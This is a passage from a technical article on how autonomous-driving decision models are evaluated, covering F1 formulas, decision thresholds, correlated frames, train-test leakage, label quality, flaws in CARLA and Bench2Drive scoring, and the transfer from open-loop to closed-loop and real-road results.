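The gap is usually much smaller. For the model that detects lane changes, the formulas give 0.72 and 0.73. But a difference of 1.5 points is as large as many published gains, and Opitz and Burst show that the choice of formula can also reverse the order of two models. They recommend the averaged F1 and ask researchers at least to name the formula they used. A team that copies a baseline's macro-F1 from another paper first needs to check which formula that paper used.

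### Moving the decision threshold

Most classifiers produce a probability for each decision, and a threshold turns it into an answer. Suppose 800 of 10,000 frames call for braking, and the same trained model runs with three thresholds:

| Brake if probability exceeds | Braking frames caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Braking F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 720 | 900 | 90.2% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 250 | 95.5% | 0.73 |
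| 0.7 | 440 | 60 | 95.8% | 0.68 |

Changing the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 13 points of F1 without changing the network. A team that tunes the threshold for its own model but leaves the baseline's at a default value can report such a gain as progress. Teams should choose both thresholds on validation data, using the same rule. To compare the networks more fairly, they can set the thresholds so that the false-alarm rates match, or show precision and recall at all thresholds.

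A new training method can have a similar effect without anyone touching a threshold. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. One version of each model first wrote a passage of counterfactual reasoning, about how the accident would not have happened without its cause. The matched control skipped that step. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct answers changed as follows:

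| Correct decision | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 21.7% | 45.7% |
| Slow down | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Keep speed | 59.3% | 45.1% |
| Unweighted average | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The average rose by 2.8 points, but accuracy would fall from 53% to 44% if four in five scenes called for keeping speed and the rest were evenly divided. On ordinary videos without an accident, the version with reasoning selected braking in 69% of cases, up from 25%.

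To test whether the model had become better at spotting danger, Oh and Lee also masked either the object that caused the accident or an irrelevant one. With reasoning, the model changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was masked and in 55% when the irrelevant object was masked. People mostly changed their decisions only when the cause was masked. Reasoning had made the model more inclined to stop, but there was no sign that it recognized hazards better.

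The same preference for cautious driving could improve scores elsewhere. In another experiment, on ordinary driving, models trained with counterfactual reasoning planned fewer sideways movements. When the recorded car moved at least half a metre sideways, the share of planned paths that did the same fell from 18.9% to 5.6%. Most nuScenes driving is straight, so a model can reduce its average error by turning less often. Oh and Lee suggest this may explain some of the gains earlier papers attributed to reasoning, but they haven't shown that it does.

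### How much information 10,000 frames contain

The usual margin of error assumes that each frame is a separate piece of evidence. Neighbouring frames show the same lorry, the same rain and the same bend, so a model that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. If $n$ frames come from drives of $m$ frames each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the correctness of two frames from the same drive, the effective sample size is

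$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 drives of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.1 between frames from the same drive, the 10,000 frames carry as much information about accuracy as 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 917, independent frames. At 92% accuracy, this widens the 95% margin of error from ±0.5 to ±1.8 percentage points.

Recording more frames per second barely helps, because with this correlation each drive is worth at most ten independent frames. If the same 10,000 frames came from 1,000 drives of ten frames each, they would be worth about 5,260 independent frames.

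Scores for rare decisions rest on even less evidence. In the lane-change example, the 400 left-change frames come from eight manoeuvres. If a model detects six of them throughout and misses the other two, its recall is 75%. The margin of error is about 4 points if the frames are treated as independent, but the interval runs from 35% to 97% if the manoeuvres are treated as the sample. Detecting one more or one fewer left change moves recall by 12.5 points, and that class makes up a third of macro-F1.

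Bootstrapping whole drives accounts for this, as long as the program adds up the confusion matrices of the sampled drives and calculates macro-F1 from the total. It shouldn't average the F1 scores of individual drives, because many drives contain no lane change.

DriveAnswer's main test has 2,830 questions, but they come from only 38 scenes. Nguyen and colleagues bootstrapped by scene and, for one trained model, Gemma-4-12B, got an accuracy interval of 78.8% to 86.2%. Treating the questions as independent would have given 81.2% to 84.0%. The wider interval is about what 410 independent questions would give. If the questions are spread evenly over the scenes, this implies a correlation of about 0.08 between results for questions from the same scene.

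The study also compared training the model with and without an extra objective. Adding the objective raised accuracy by 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to 1.25. This interval is about a quarter as wide as the one for a single model, because both versions answered the same questions. It still includes zero, so Nguyen and colleagues don't claim a consistent improvement. Their gains over the untrained models are far larger. The share of questions on which Gemma gave the right answer, correctly refused when evidence was missing and correctly located the evidence nearly tripled, to 63.3%. The intervals account for variation from the choice of scenes, but not from repeating the training.

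### Near-copies in the test set

Correlated frames cause a more serious problem if a team splits them at random into training and test sets. If 80% of the 10,000 frames are used for training, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. At 50 km/h, the car moves 1.4 metres between frames, so neighbouring images are almost identical and nearly always have the same label.

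A program that finds the most similar training image and copies its label would do very well on this test without learning anything about new roads. The leak also favours networks that memorize more, so a larger model may beat a smaller one on the random split but lose to it on new drives. A validation set from the same shuffle won't reveal the problem because it contains near-copies too.

The split between training and test data should match the claim. Keeping each drive within one set tests the model on new trips, possibly along familiar roads. A claim about new drivers requires a split by driver, and a claim about new places requires a split by location. DriveAnswer keeps each scene within one set. De Cristofaro and colleagues took at most one lane-keeping segment from each vehicle's path, so two such segments from the same path can't end up in different sets. But they describe their 60/20/20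 split as being by sample, and each sample also contains the movements of up to eight surrounding vehicles. Two cars driving side by side could therefore end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set, each appearing in the other's sample as a neighbour.

Even when no driver appears in both the training and test data, a model may still be able to use a shortcut. In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving from 465 people and tested whether a model could use a few minutes of sample driving to recognize drivers who were not in its training data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a true match above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A model with only forward video scored 0.937, and one with vehicle signals such as speed and acceleration scored 0.935.

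The video representation also predicted the car's route at 347 times the rate of guessing. When Wang and colleagues compared only stretches with the same vehicle model and similar driving conditions, the video score fell to 0.675 and the vehicle-signal score to 0.811. Much of the video model's apparent skill probably came from recognizing the places where each person drives. A decision model could use the same shortcut by learning that cars usually change lane at a particular slip road.

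### The DriveDNA audit

The choice of test data can also distort the size of a gain. Before releasing the benchmark in July 2026, Wang and colleagues examined their procedure for measuring whether knowledge of a particular driver helps a model predict that driver's acceleration and steering. They used log-likelihood rather than accuracy or F1. Log-likelihood rises as a model assigns a higher probability to what the driver actually did.

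At first, one seed controlled both the randomness of training and the choice of drives for the evaluation. The gain was 1.16 on one seed, 0.05 on the next and 0.67 on the third. The team then froze the evaluation split and reran the same three training seeds:

| Training seed | Split changes with the seed | Fixed split |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.17 |

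A gain of 1.16 means that the recorded behaviour is about 3.2 times as likely under the model when the model has information about the driver. A gain of 0.07 means that it is about 7% more likely. The same trained model produced both gains, so the difference between them came entirely from the evaluation data.

Log-likelihood is especially sensitive to a few badly predicted moments, which can dominate the average. Accuracy is unlikely to swing as much, because one frame among 10,000 can change it by at most 0.01 percentage points. F1 for a rare class is more sensitive than accuracy. If a test set contains eight left lane changes, removing three of them changes the result considerably.

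DriveDNA now fixes its evaluation data and uses seeds only for training. This makes models comparable, but a fixed split can still favour one of them by chance. The team should also bootstrap the test drivers, or repeat the whole comparison on several splits, using both models on each. Reporting only the most favourable split would be another form of picking the best run.

### What the labels record

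Few datasets record what a driver decided, so researchers usually infer the decision from what the car did next. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) assigns one of six labels based on the acceleration and change of heading over the following three seconds. *DriveMA* (2026) sets its thresholds by clustering recorded paths, and *SteerVLA* (2026) has a language model label nuScenes drives from images and vehicle data. The label "slow down" can therefore mean different things in different papers, which makes their F1 scores hard to compare.

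Any cut-off also separates cases that are practically the same. With a three-second horizon in the highD study, a car that crosses the line in 2.9 seconds is labelled as changing lane, and one that crosses in 3.1 seconds is labelled as keeping it. With three seconds of past movement as input, the accuracy of the best transformer, a network that relates every time step to every other, falls from 96.7% to 82.8% as the horizon grows from three seconds to six. The accuracies reported in two papers could therefore differ by ten points or more just because their horizons differ.

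Automatic labels can be wrong. People checked DriveDNA's labels against video and confirmed at least 94.8% of sampled events in each of five classes, including braking and turning at junctions. For lane changes, they reviewed 36,488 candidates and confirmed only 61.2%, partly because of faulty lane tracking on several Ford models. Wang and colleagues released only the confirmed cases as lane changes. If they had labelled every candidate a lane change, a perfect detector would have had a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of only 0.76, even if the automatic rules had missed no real lane changes. A model that learned to reproduce the tracking errors could have scored higher than the perfect detector.

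Small gains near the top of the scale are hard to interpret, as the highD comparison shows. De Cristofaro and colleagues conclude that transformers performed best, and the best transformer leads by 1.2 to 2.6 points in eight of the twelve combinations of horizon and input length, mostly at longer horizons. At the three-second horizon, however, it trails one of their convolutional networks, which look for short patterns in the movement data, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Each figure is a single value on one fixed split. The smallest test set has about 1,530 samples, which gives each model a margin of error of 1.9 points even if the samples are independent.

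The third network type, the LSTM, processes the movement one step at a time. Its listed layer dimensions are only one or two, compared with 128 for the best transformer's internal representation, so it may have been a weak baseline. The transformer's advantage at long horizons is plausible, but supporting it would require repeated training runs and a split by recording.

### More than one right answer

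A driver behind a slow cyclist may wait or overtake, and both can be safe. The recording contains only one of these choices, so a model that makes the other gets no credit. If two actions are equally acceptable in 10% of scenes and drivers choose between them at random, even a perfect driver would average only 95% accuracy. A model that scores 96% has either been lucky or learned something about the habits of the recorded drivers.

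*CARE Drive* (2026) tests vision-language models on the cyclist case. Without further guidance, the models stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs of every configuration. When the prompt included human reasons for and against overtaking, the models shifted toward overtaking, which experts recommended. What counts as correct here depends on a judgement about priorities that the image doesn't contain. Repeated runs also matter, because a language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same question.

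One solution is to have several people label each scene and accept every action that enough of them consider reasonable. Another is to tell the model which action to take. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses CARLA scenes in which two actions are feasible and tests each scene twice, once with an instruction for each action. A model that always turns left scores 50 out of 100 when instructions to turn left or go straight are scored separately, but zero when it must follow both to score. For 93.2% of successful drives by the main models tested in CARLA, the model did not also succeed in the same scene under the opposite instruction. A model may therefore succeed on a single instruction only because it would have taken that action anyway.

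### Unequal mistakes

F1 gives a missed braking frame and a false alarm the same weight. If a miss is counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error totals in the threshold example are 2,500 for a threshold of 0.3, 4,250 for 0.5 and 7,260 for 0.7. The 0.3 threshold is then the best of the three, although it has the lowest accuracy and F1.

If the probabilities are accurate, braking pays whenever the expected cost of not braking is higher. With $p$ as the probability that braking is necessary, that means

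$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$$

With a cost ratio of 20, meaning that a missed hazard counts 20 times as much as unnecessary braking, the best threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. A team can't calculate the right ratio from a dataset, because unnecessary braking also annoys passengers and can cause a rear-end collision. The team can still publish the complete confusion table, state its cost ratio before the test and show whether its model also performs better under other reasonable ratios.

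### From a correct label to a safe drive

A frame-by-frame score doesn't measure safety, even when every label is correct. Suppose two models each decide wrongly in ten of 1,000 frames, at ten frames a second, so both are 99% accurate. One makes ten scattered errors, each lasting a tenth of a second, which a controller may smooth out. The other makes all ten in a row and ignores a stopped car for a second. A model that starts a three-second braking manoeuvre half a second late is right in 25 of the 30 frames, but at 54 km/h the car travels another 7.5 metres before it begins to slow.

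A recording also hides the consequences of a mistake, because the next frame still comes from a car whose human driver braked in time.

*Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a vision-language model makes a driving decision, such as slowing down, and a separate planner draws the path. It reports a 19.3% improvement in F1 over the earlier version, Senna, from 0.637 to 0.760. That is a relative gain, equal to 12.3 points. More importantly, this F1 compares the decision with the system's own planned path, so it measures whether the planner follows the decision, not whether the decision is correct. If the language model chooses to accelerate toward a red light and the planned path does the same, the two still count as a match.

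Both versions learned from the same data, which makes the comparison fairer. But Senna-2 already scored 0.701 before the training stages designed to align its two parts, so about half of the gain has another cause, such as the new network design. Song and colleagues report one F1 value for each version, with no measure of spread.

The Senna-2 paper calculated F1 on recorded driving but also tested the system in closed loop, in 256 traffic scenes reconstructed from real drives. The tested car was at fault for a collision in 11.1% of scenes with Senna and 7.7% with Senna-2, roughly 28 scenes against 20. If the two results were independent, p would be about 0.19. Senna-2's last training stage reduced the at-fault collision rate from 11.8% to 7.7%, while F1 went from 0.764 to 0.760, so if the reduction is real, F1 didn't reflect it.

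Agreement between decision and path is still worth measuring, since a correct decision is useless if the planned path doesn't follow it. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports the mismatch between the two as a "say-do gap" on Bench2Drive, alongside driving score and success rate. These measures aren't interchangeable. In CARLA scenes with passable and blocked roads, Bulat and colleagues found that models ranked differently on decision accuracy than on driving score. To show that its classifier makes driving safer, a team has to connect the classifier and the baseline to the same planner and controller and run both in closed loop.

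## Does a higher score mean better driving?

A closed-loop gain can persist across many runs and training seeds without reflecting better driving. The scoring formula may give points for behaviour that no passenger would want, or the model may have improved only on the benchmark's scenes.

### Scoring more by stopping early

On CARLA's long routes, a weak model can raise its driving score by parking. Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out when this pays. Suppose a model commits offences at a steady rate, so that every kilometre multiplies its score by the same factor $I$. If it stops after a fraction $x$ of a route of $L$ kilometres, its score is roughly

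$$DS(x) = 100\,x\,I^{Lx}$$

Driving further raises route completion, $x$, but also brings more penalties. For TransFuser++ on the long validation routes in Town13, the estimated penalty factor per kilometre, $I$, is 0.43. On a 10.3-kilometre route, the score then peaks after 1.2 kilometres, 11.5% of the way along. The formula gives 4.2 points for stopping there and 0.02 for driving to the end.

Zimmerlin and colleagues then programmed TransFuser++ to stop after 1.5 kilometres. Its average route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%, but its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The same network drove both times, so the score rose fivefold with no improvement in driving. The full drive's 0.96 was itself higher than the formula's 0.02, probably because offences vary a lot between routes. None of the good entries on the official leaderboard at the time completed more than 18.1% of the route on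 average. The researchers conclude that all of these entries were stopping early in some form, whether or not their developers intended it.

Their correction replaces the accumulated penalty with the penalty per kilometre:

$$\text{normalized } DS = \text{route completion} \times I$$

Because $I$ doesn't grow with distance, completing more of the route always raises the score. TransFuser++ gets a normalized score of 4.94 when it keeps driving, but only about 2 when it stops early, as estimated from its average completion and penalty.

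CARLA's 2025 formula also removes the incentive to stop early if offences come at a steady rate. Suppose their coefficients add up to 1 per kilometre on a 10.3-kilometre route. Stopping after 1.2 kilometres scores 11.7/2.2 = 5.3, and finishing scores 100/11.3 = 8.8.

Bench2Drive still uses the old formula, but its routes are short. If offences occur at a steady rate, stopping early raises the score only when the penalty multiplier for the whole route would be below 0.37, which takes about two vehicle collisions in 150 metres. However, each Bench2Drive route has a single hazard, so offences don't occur at a steady rate, and the formula can go wrong in another way.

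### Driving into a blocked road

Bulat and colleagues parked two cars on opposite sides of a CARLA road and narrowed the gap between them across 12 settings, from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and they labelled gaps under 2.30 metres as blocked to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. The right decision in the four narrowest settings is therefore to stop. With three traffic seeds per setting, each model had 12 blocked runs.

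| Model | Stopped | Hit a parked car | Average driving score when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |

In its other three runs, PlanT 2.0 squeezed through a 2.07-metre gap without contact.

SimLingo drove into the blockage every time and got the highest score. The scoring formula makes this possible. If the blockage is 40% of the way along the route, a car that stops there scores at most 40, while a car that pushes past a parked vehicle and finishes the route scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. CARLA's newer formula would give the second car almost the same score, 100/1.70 = 59. Success rate doesn't separate the two drives, since neither car finishes the route without an offence.

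Hitting a parked car doesn't always raise a model's score. BridgeDrive also hit the blockage in every run, once pushing a parked car 55 metres, and its average score was lower than that of every model that stopped. But in one run with the gap fully closed, BridgeDrive scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1 with the same traffic seed.

Bulat and colleagues propose decision accuracy as an additional measure:

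$$DA = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{clean passes}}{\text{passable runs}} + \frac{\text{stops}}{\text{blocked runs}}\right)$$

Decision accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the car passes without contact when the road is passable, and how often it stops when the road is blocked. TFv6 stopped in all 12 blocked runs but did not drive through in 8 of the 24 passable ones, so its decision accuracy in this test is at most (16/24 + 1)/2 = 0.83. A car that always stops gets 0.5, and one that never stops gets at most 0.5.

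The overall figures average the results of this test and two others that involve left turns across oncoming traffic. One of the turn tests varies the speed of the oncoming cars, and the other varies their spacing. In both, the right decision is to wait if even a car that is already rolling could not clear the gap with half a second to spare.

| Model | Decision accuracy | 95% interval | Driving score |
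|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 0.74 | 0.67–0.81 | 79.8 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 | 0.53–0.68 | 75.5 |
| PlanT 2.0, checkpoint 1 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.61 | 72.6 |
| PlanT 2.0, checkpoint 3 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 71.4 |
| TransFuser++ | 0.49 | 0.41–0.57 | 59.5 |
| PlanT 2.0, checkpoint 2 | 0.47 | 0.42–0.50 | 70.4 |
| HiP-AD | 0.44 | 0.39–0.49 | 70.4 |
| SimLingo | 0.28 | 0.19–0.36 | 63.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0.26 | 0.18–0.35 | 71.8 |

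The two measures agree on the top three, although the intervals of neighbouring entries overlap there. BridgeDrive drops from fourth place to last, and TransFuser++ rises from last to fifth. The intervals for SimLingo and BridgeDrive lie below all the others. These two stayed at the bottom when Bulat and colleagues varied the half-second margin between zero and one second, and when they counted the 2.07-metre gap as passable.

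Decision accuracy can't replace the driving score. A car that never moved would score 0.50, higher than five of the nine entries. PlanT 2.0's third checkpoint also scores 0.50, because it passed cleanly whenever passage was possible but never stopped. Papers should therefore report both how often a model passes cleanly when it can and how often it stops when it can't. The measure also ignores severity, so scraping a mirror counts the same as pushing a car down the road.

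The left turns were hard for every model. In the 29 runs where waiting was right, the expert waited 13 times, TFv6 six times and BridgeDrive three times. No other learned model waited in any of them, not even TransFuser++, which had stopped at every blocked gap between parked cars.

### Comfortable because it is stuck

Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score. It cuts each drive into one-second segments. A segment counts as comfortable if six measures, including acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and turning rate, stay within limits that nuPlan's developers derived from human driving.

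Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight models on all 220 routes and found that this score mostly measures how long a car stands still. The score's correlation with the share of time spent stationary was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

Part of the cause is faulty code. The jerk calculation assumes ten readings per second, but CARLA records twenty, so the result is twice the correct value. The code also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes those limits about 57 times too strict. As a result, nearly every second of driving fails the comfort test, while every second of standing still passes. If every moving second fails, a car that finishes its route in 20 seconds gets a comfort score of zero, while one that drives for 20 seconds and then gets stuck for 30 gets 60%.

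Correcting the code reduced the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length instead of one-second segments, which reduced it to 0.06. In the new comfort ranking, VAD fell from first to fifth, SimLingo fell from third to last, and Orion, which is built on a language model, rose from seventh to first.

Eight models are a small sample, but the original problem is clear, since the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from 0.84 to 0.99 by the usual approximation. The interval for the last one runs from −0.67 to 0.73, which is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The correction's design is a better reason to trust it, because a stationary car doesn't enter any new stretch of road and so can't raise its comfort score by waiting. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues checked the new score against driving speed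 and found that faster models tended to be less comfortable, as one would expect, but they didn't compare it with passengers' opinions.

With the corrected score, and after adjusting for speed, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no sign of a trade-off between driving score and comfort, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak one. With the faulty score, models with higher driving scores had lower comfort scores, with a correlation of −0.73.

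### Do open-loop gains carry over to closed-loop driving?

AD-MLP had a low open-loop error without any view of the road, but one model can't show how often better open-loop scores go with better driving. Three studies measured the correlation between the two across groups of models. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

| Study | Open-loop measure | Closed-loop measure | Models | Correlation |
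|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues, 2018 | Steering error, front camera | CARLA success rate | better half of 45 | 0.39 |
| | Steering error, three cameras | CARLA success rate | better half of 45 | 0.77 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2025 | One simulated plan per scene | nuPlan score | 83 | 0.83 |
| | Two-stage pseudo-simulation | nuPlan score | 83 | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | L2 error | CARLA driving score | 7 | 0.14 |
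| | NAVSIM's PDM score | Bench2Drive driving score | 8 | 0.90 |

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, varying the training data, network size and training method. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with its success in an unfamiliar town. Two of the networks had almost the same average error, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed had made a steering mistake in the middle of a turn that was large enough to cause a crash but too brief to change its average error much.

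Adding recordings from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.77. A sideways view resembles the view from a car that has turned off course, so these images test whether the network can steer back.

Pseudo-simulation, the two-stage method in NAVSIM's second version, applies the same idea to planned paths. Cao and colleagues found that it predicted closed-loop scores slightly better than a single plan did. It needed 13 plans per scene on average, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation.

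Although 83 planners is a large sample for this field, many were variants of a few designs, including 24 versions of Urban Driver and 22 of PlanCNN. The planners also received the exact positions of other road users, so the correlation doesn't show whether the artificial camera images are good enough. In a separate test of one camera-based model, replacing real images with artificial ones from the same position only lowered its planning score from 62.3 to 61.0.

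Wang and colleagues collected published results for models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Their last two correlations use ranks instead of scores. They report a correlation of −0.36 for L2 error, but the figures in their table give −0.14. With seven models, neither value is clearly different from zero.

The PDM score matched closed-loop results much better, with 25 of the 28 pairs among the eight models in the same order on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, and part of the agreement comes from including weak models. Among the five models with the highest PDM scores, the correlation is only 0.6. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 are just 0.4 points apart on NAVSIM (91.6 and 92.0) but 22 points apart on Bench2Drive (66.8 and 89.2). NAVSIM can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but a half-point lead on it is a poor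 guide to closed-loop driving.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low driving score to excessive caution. SafeDrive has the best collision and road-edge scores of the eight models but makes less progress than the two leading models, and they argue that CARLA penalizes it for driving slowly. This explanation is doubtful because the Bench2Drive scores they used don't count slow driving. The order could also have changed because the models were trained separately for the two benchmarks, sometimes with different image networks or sensors, or because most of the published scores come from single runs.

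### Known situations with one change

A model can also learn the benchmark's particular scenes. Most CARLA benchmarks use the same objects and kinds of situations as the training data. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much this matters with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other contains an altered version, for example with an animal instead of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar obstacle instead of a row of traffic cones.

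They tested seven learned models with three evaluation seeds each:

| Model | Success, standard | Success, changed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |

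The average drop of 22.8% is relative to each model's starting level. In absolute terms, success fell by an average of 15 percentage points. The researchers had extended their rule-based expert to handle the new situations, and it lost less than 2%, so the changed routes were solvable.

TransFuser++ moved from third place to first, and SimLingo from second to fourth. The new order of these two isn't certain, because their gap on the changed routes is only about six routes in 100. But SimLingo's 24-point loss is far too large to be chance. The three weakest models kept their places, so the benchmark's ranking still held for large differences.

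Individual failures reveal more than average scores. PlanT 2.0's score at construction sites fell from 100 to zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign, even though the model receives the exact positions of objects. TransFuser++ failed completely when they removed the sign instead. Each model had apparently learned to react to one familiar part of the site instead of checking whether the lane was free.

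In another test, a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a street, blocked the whole road. The four strongest models, which had nearly perfect scores on the matching standard routes, all scored zero. They included TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance and isn't affected by a picture. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases, and its written output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

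Other changes did little harm. The models usually still braked for unfamiliar animals, altered stop signs and different vehicles ahead, and the four strongest lost only 7% on average in these situations. (This figure and the scores in the previous two paragraphs combine driving score and success rate.) The models had therefore learned something general about slowing down, but much less about going around an obstacle or waiting at a blocked road.

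Fail2Drive doesn't show how often the situations it tests occur. A wall across the road with a photograph of a street on it is so rare that failing there would barely change a model's average over ordinary traffic. But construction sites without cones are common, and a model's Bench2Drive score doesn't indicate whether it will fail at them.

### The same road in another simulator

A gain might also depend on CARLA itself, including its graphics, vehicle physics and traffic behaviour. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping models in three other simulators (Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG). In one example, they rebuilt the same 70-metre road with three bends in each simulator. The same model stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

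They then used a search program to find roads on which the models failed. When the program used one simulator, an average of 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the others. When it ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads where the results agreed, the share rose to 70%.

The 47% figure probably understates how often simulators agree on ordinary roads, because the search targets roads that a model can barely handle or can't handle at all. Some of the disagreement may also come from variation between repeated runs. These were simple lane-keeping tests without traffic or junctions, so they can't show whether a CARLA ranking would change in another simulator. They do show that a crash in one simulator isn't enough to establish a fault in the model. Agreement between simulators isn't proof either, since they may all simplify tyres or camera images in the same way.

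### From CARLA to real roads

An inaccurate simulator can still rank models correctly. If unrealistic images lower every model's score by ten points, the order stays the same. The order can change if the simulator's errors affect some models more than others, for instance if artificial images make a camera-only model less accurate while a model with lidar gets unrealistically clean distance readings.

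The best argument for trusting CARLA's rankings is that they partly agree with results on real camera images. The 0.90 correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive supports both this agreement and the usefulness of NAVSIM. TransFuser was also designed in CARLA, yet when *NAVSIM* trained it on real recordings, it slightly outscored UniAD, a model developed on real data. A design that worked only because of CARLA's graphics or physics would probably have done much worse.

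In the March 2026 results that Cao and colleagues list for the harder second version of NAVSIM, a camera-only TransFuser scores 25.1 and its sixth-generation successor scores 31.9, so the newer design is also better on real scenes. But the best learned planner scores 54.5. The TransFuser family is therefore far behind on this benchmark despite leading on Bench2Drive, although the versions differ in their sensors and training data.

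NAVSIM uses real images but simulates the driving, so both benchmarks could miss the same problems, such as brakes that respond slowly or a human driver who reacts unexpectedly. Cao and colleagues state that they have not shown any correlation with real vehicles' performance. Gerstenecker and colleagues likewise say they have not shown that Fail2Drive's results transfer to real vehicles. They argue that a model should be robust in CARLA before anyone expects it to be robust on the road, but that robustness in CARLA isn't enough.

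Many studies examine the gap between simulation and reality, but few of them test end-to-end models, the kind that Bench2Drive ranks. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Only 37 tested complete driving systems, and eight of those 37 tested end-to-end systems. Most of the rest examined a single part, such as object detection or steering control, or the simulator itself.

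The studies also rarely trace the consequences of a difference between simulation and reality. A study might show that simulated lidar readings resemble real ones, but not whether the remaining differences change how the car drives or whether it passes the test. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Three of the 235 studies covered all four groups.

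They distinguish two ways a simulated result can be wrong. False confidence means the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm is the reverse. To measure both, they call for benchmarks that run the same system through matching scenarios in simulation and with a physical vehicle, and report all four combinations of pass and fail. The invented results below show why this matters for comparing models. Each model drives 100 scenarios in a simulator and again on a test track.

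| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 74 | 70 |
| Passes in simulation, fails on the track | 6 | 18 |
| Fails in simulation, passes on the track | 4 | 5 |
| Fails both | 16 | 7 |
| **Total passed in simulation** | 80 | 88 |
| **Total passed on the track** | 78 | 75 |

Model B scores eight points higher than the other model in simulation but three points lower on the track, because the simulator misses three times as many of Model B's failures. Repeating the simulated drives would make the estimate of the eight-point lead more precise, but would not bring it closer to the track result.

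## How do recent papers report their comparisons?

Readers of a driving paper have to judge a claimed gain from a results table and a short account of how the team produced it. *MOVER* (November 2026) is a good first example because it reports the score for every training seed and states that its closed-loop gain isn't statistically significant.

MOVER is an add-on for existing driving models. Some of these models predict the next few seconds mainly from what has changed between frames, and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb barely changes. The add-on learns to give extra weight to parts of the scene that this kind of prediction may neglect. For the closed-loop test, the researchers added it to BridgeDrive-LEAD, a version of BridgeDrive that learned from LEAD's expert. They also trained two matched controls. One gets the same extra training without the add-on. The other has the add-on but gives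 every part of the scene equal weight. These are the driving scores on Bench2Drive:

| Training seed | Extra training only | Equal weights | MOVER | MOVER minus equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.95 | 96.25 | 96.61 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 95.12 | 95.48 | 95.83 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 95.68 | 96.02 | 97.12 | 1.10 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 95.58 ± 0.42 | 95.92 ± 0.40 | 96.52 ± 0.65 | 0.60 ± 0.43 |

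Each trained model drove the 220 routes once, so the spread mixes the effect of retraining with the randomness of a single simulator run. MOVER beat both controls with every seed, but the 95% interval for its gain over equal weights runs from −0.47 to 1.67 points. The researchers call the result "consistent in sign but not statistically resolved", and in the abstract they describe the margin as within seed variation. If the true standard deviation of the gains is 0.43 points, an experiment with about seven pairs of trained models would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.60 points. A standard deviation estimated from only three gains is unreliable, so the experiment might need many more pairs.

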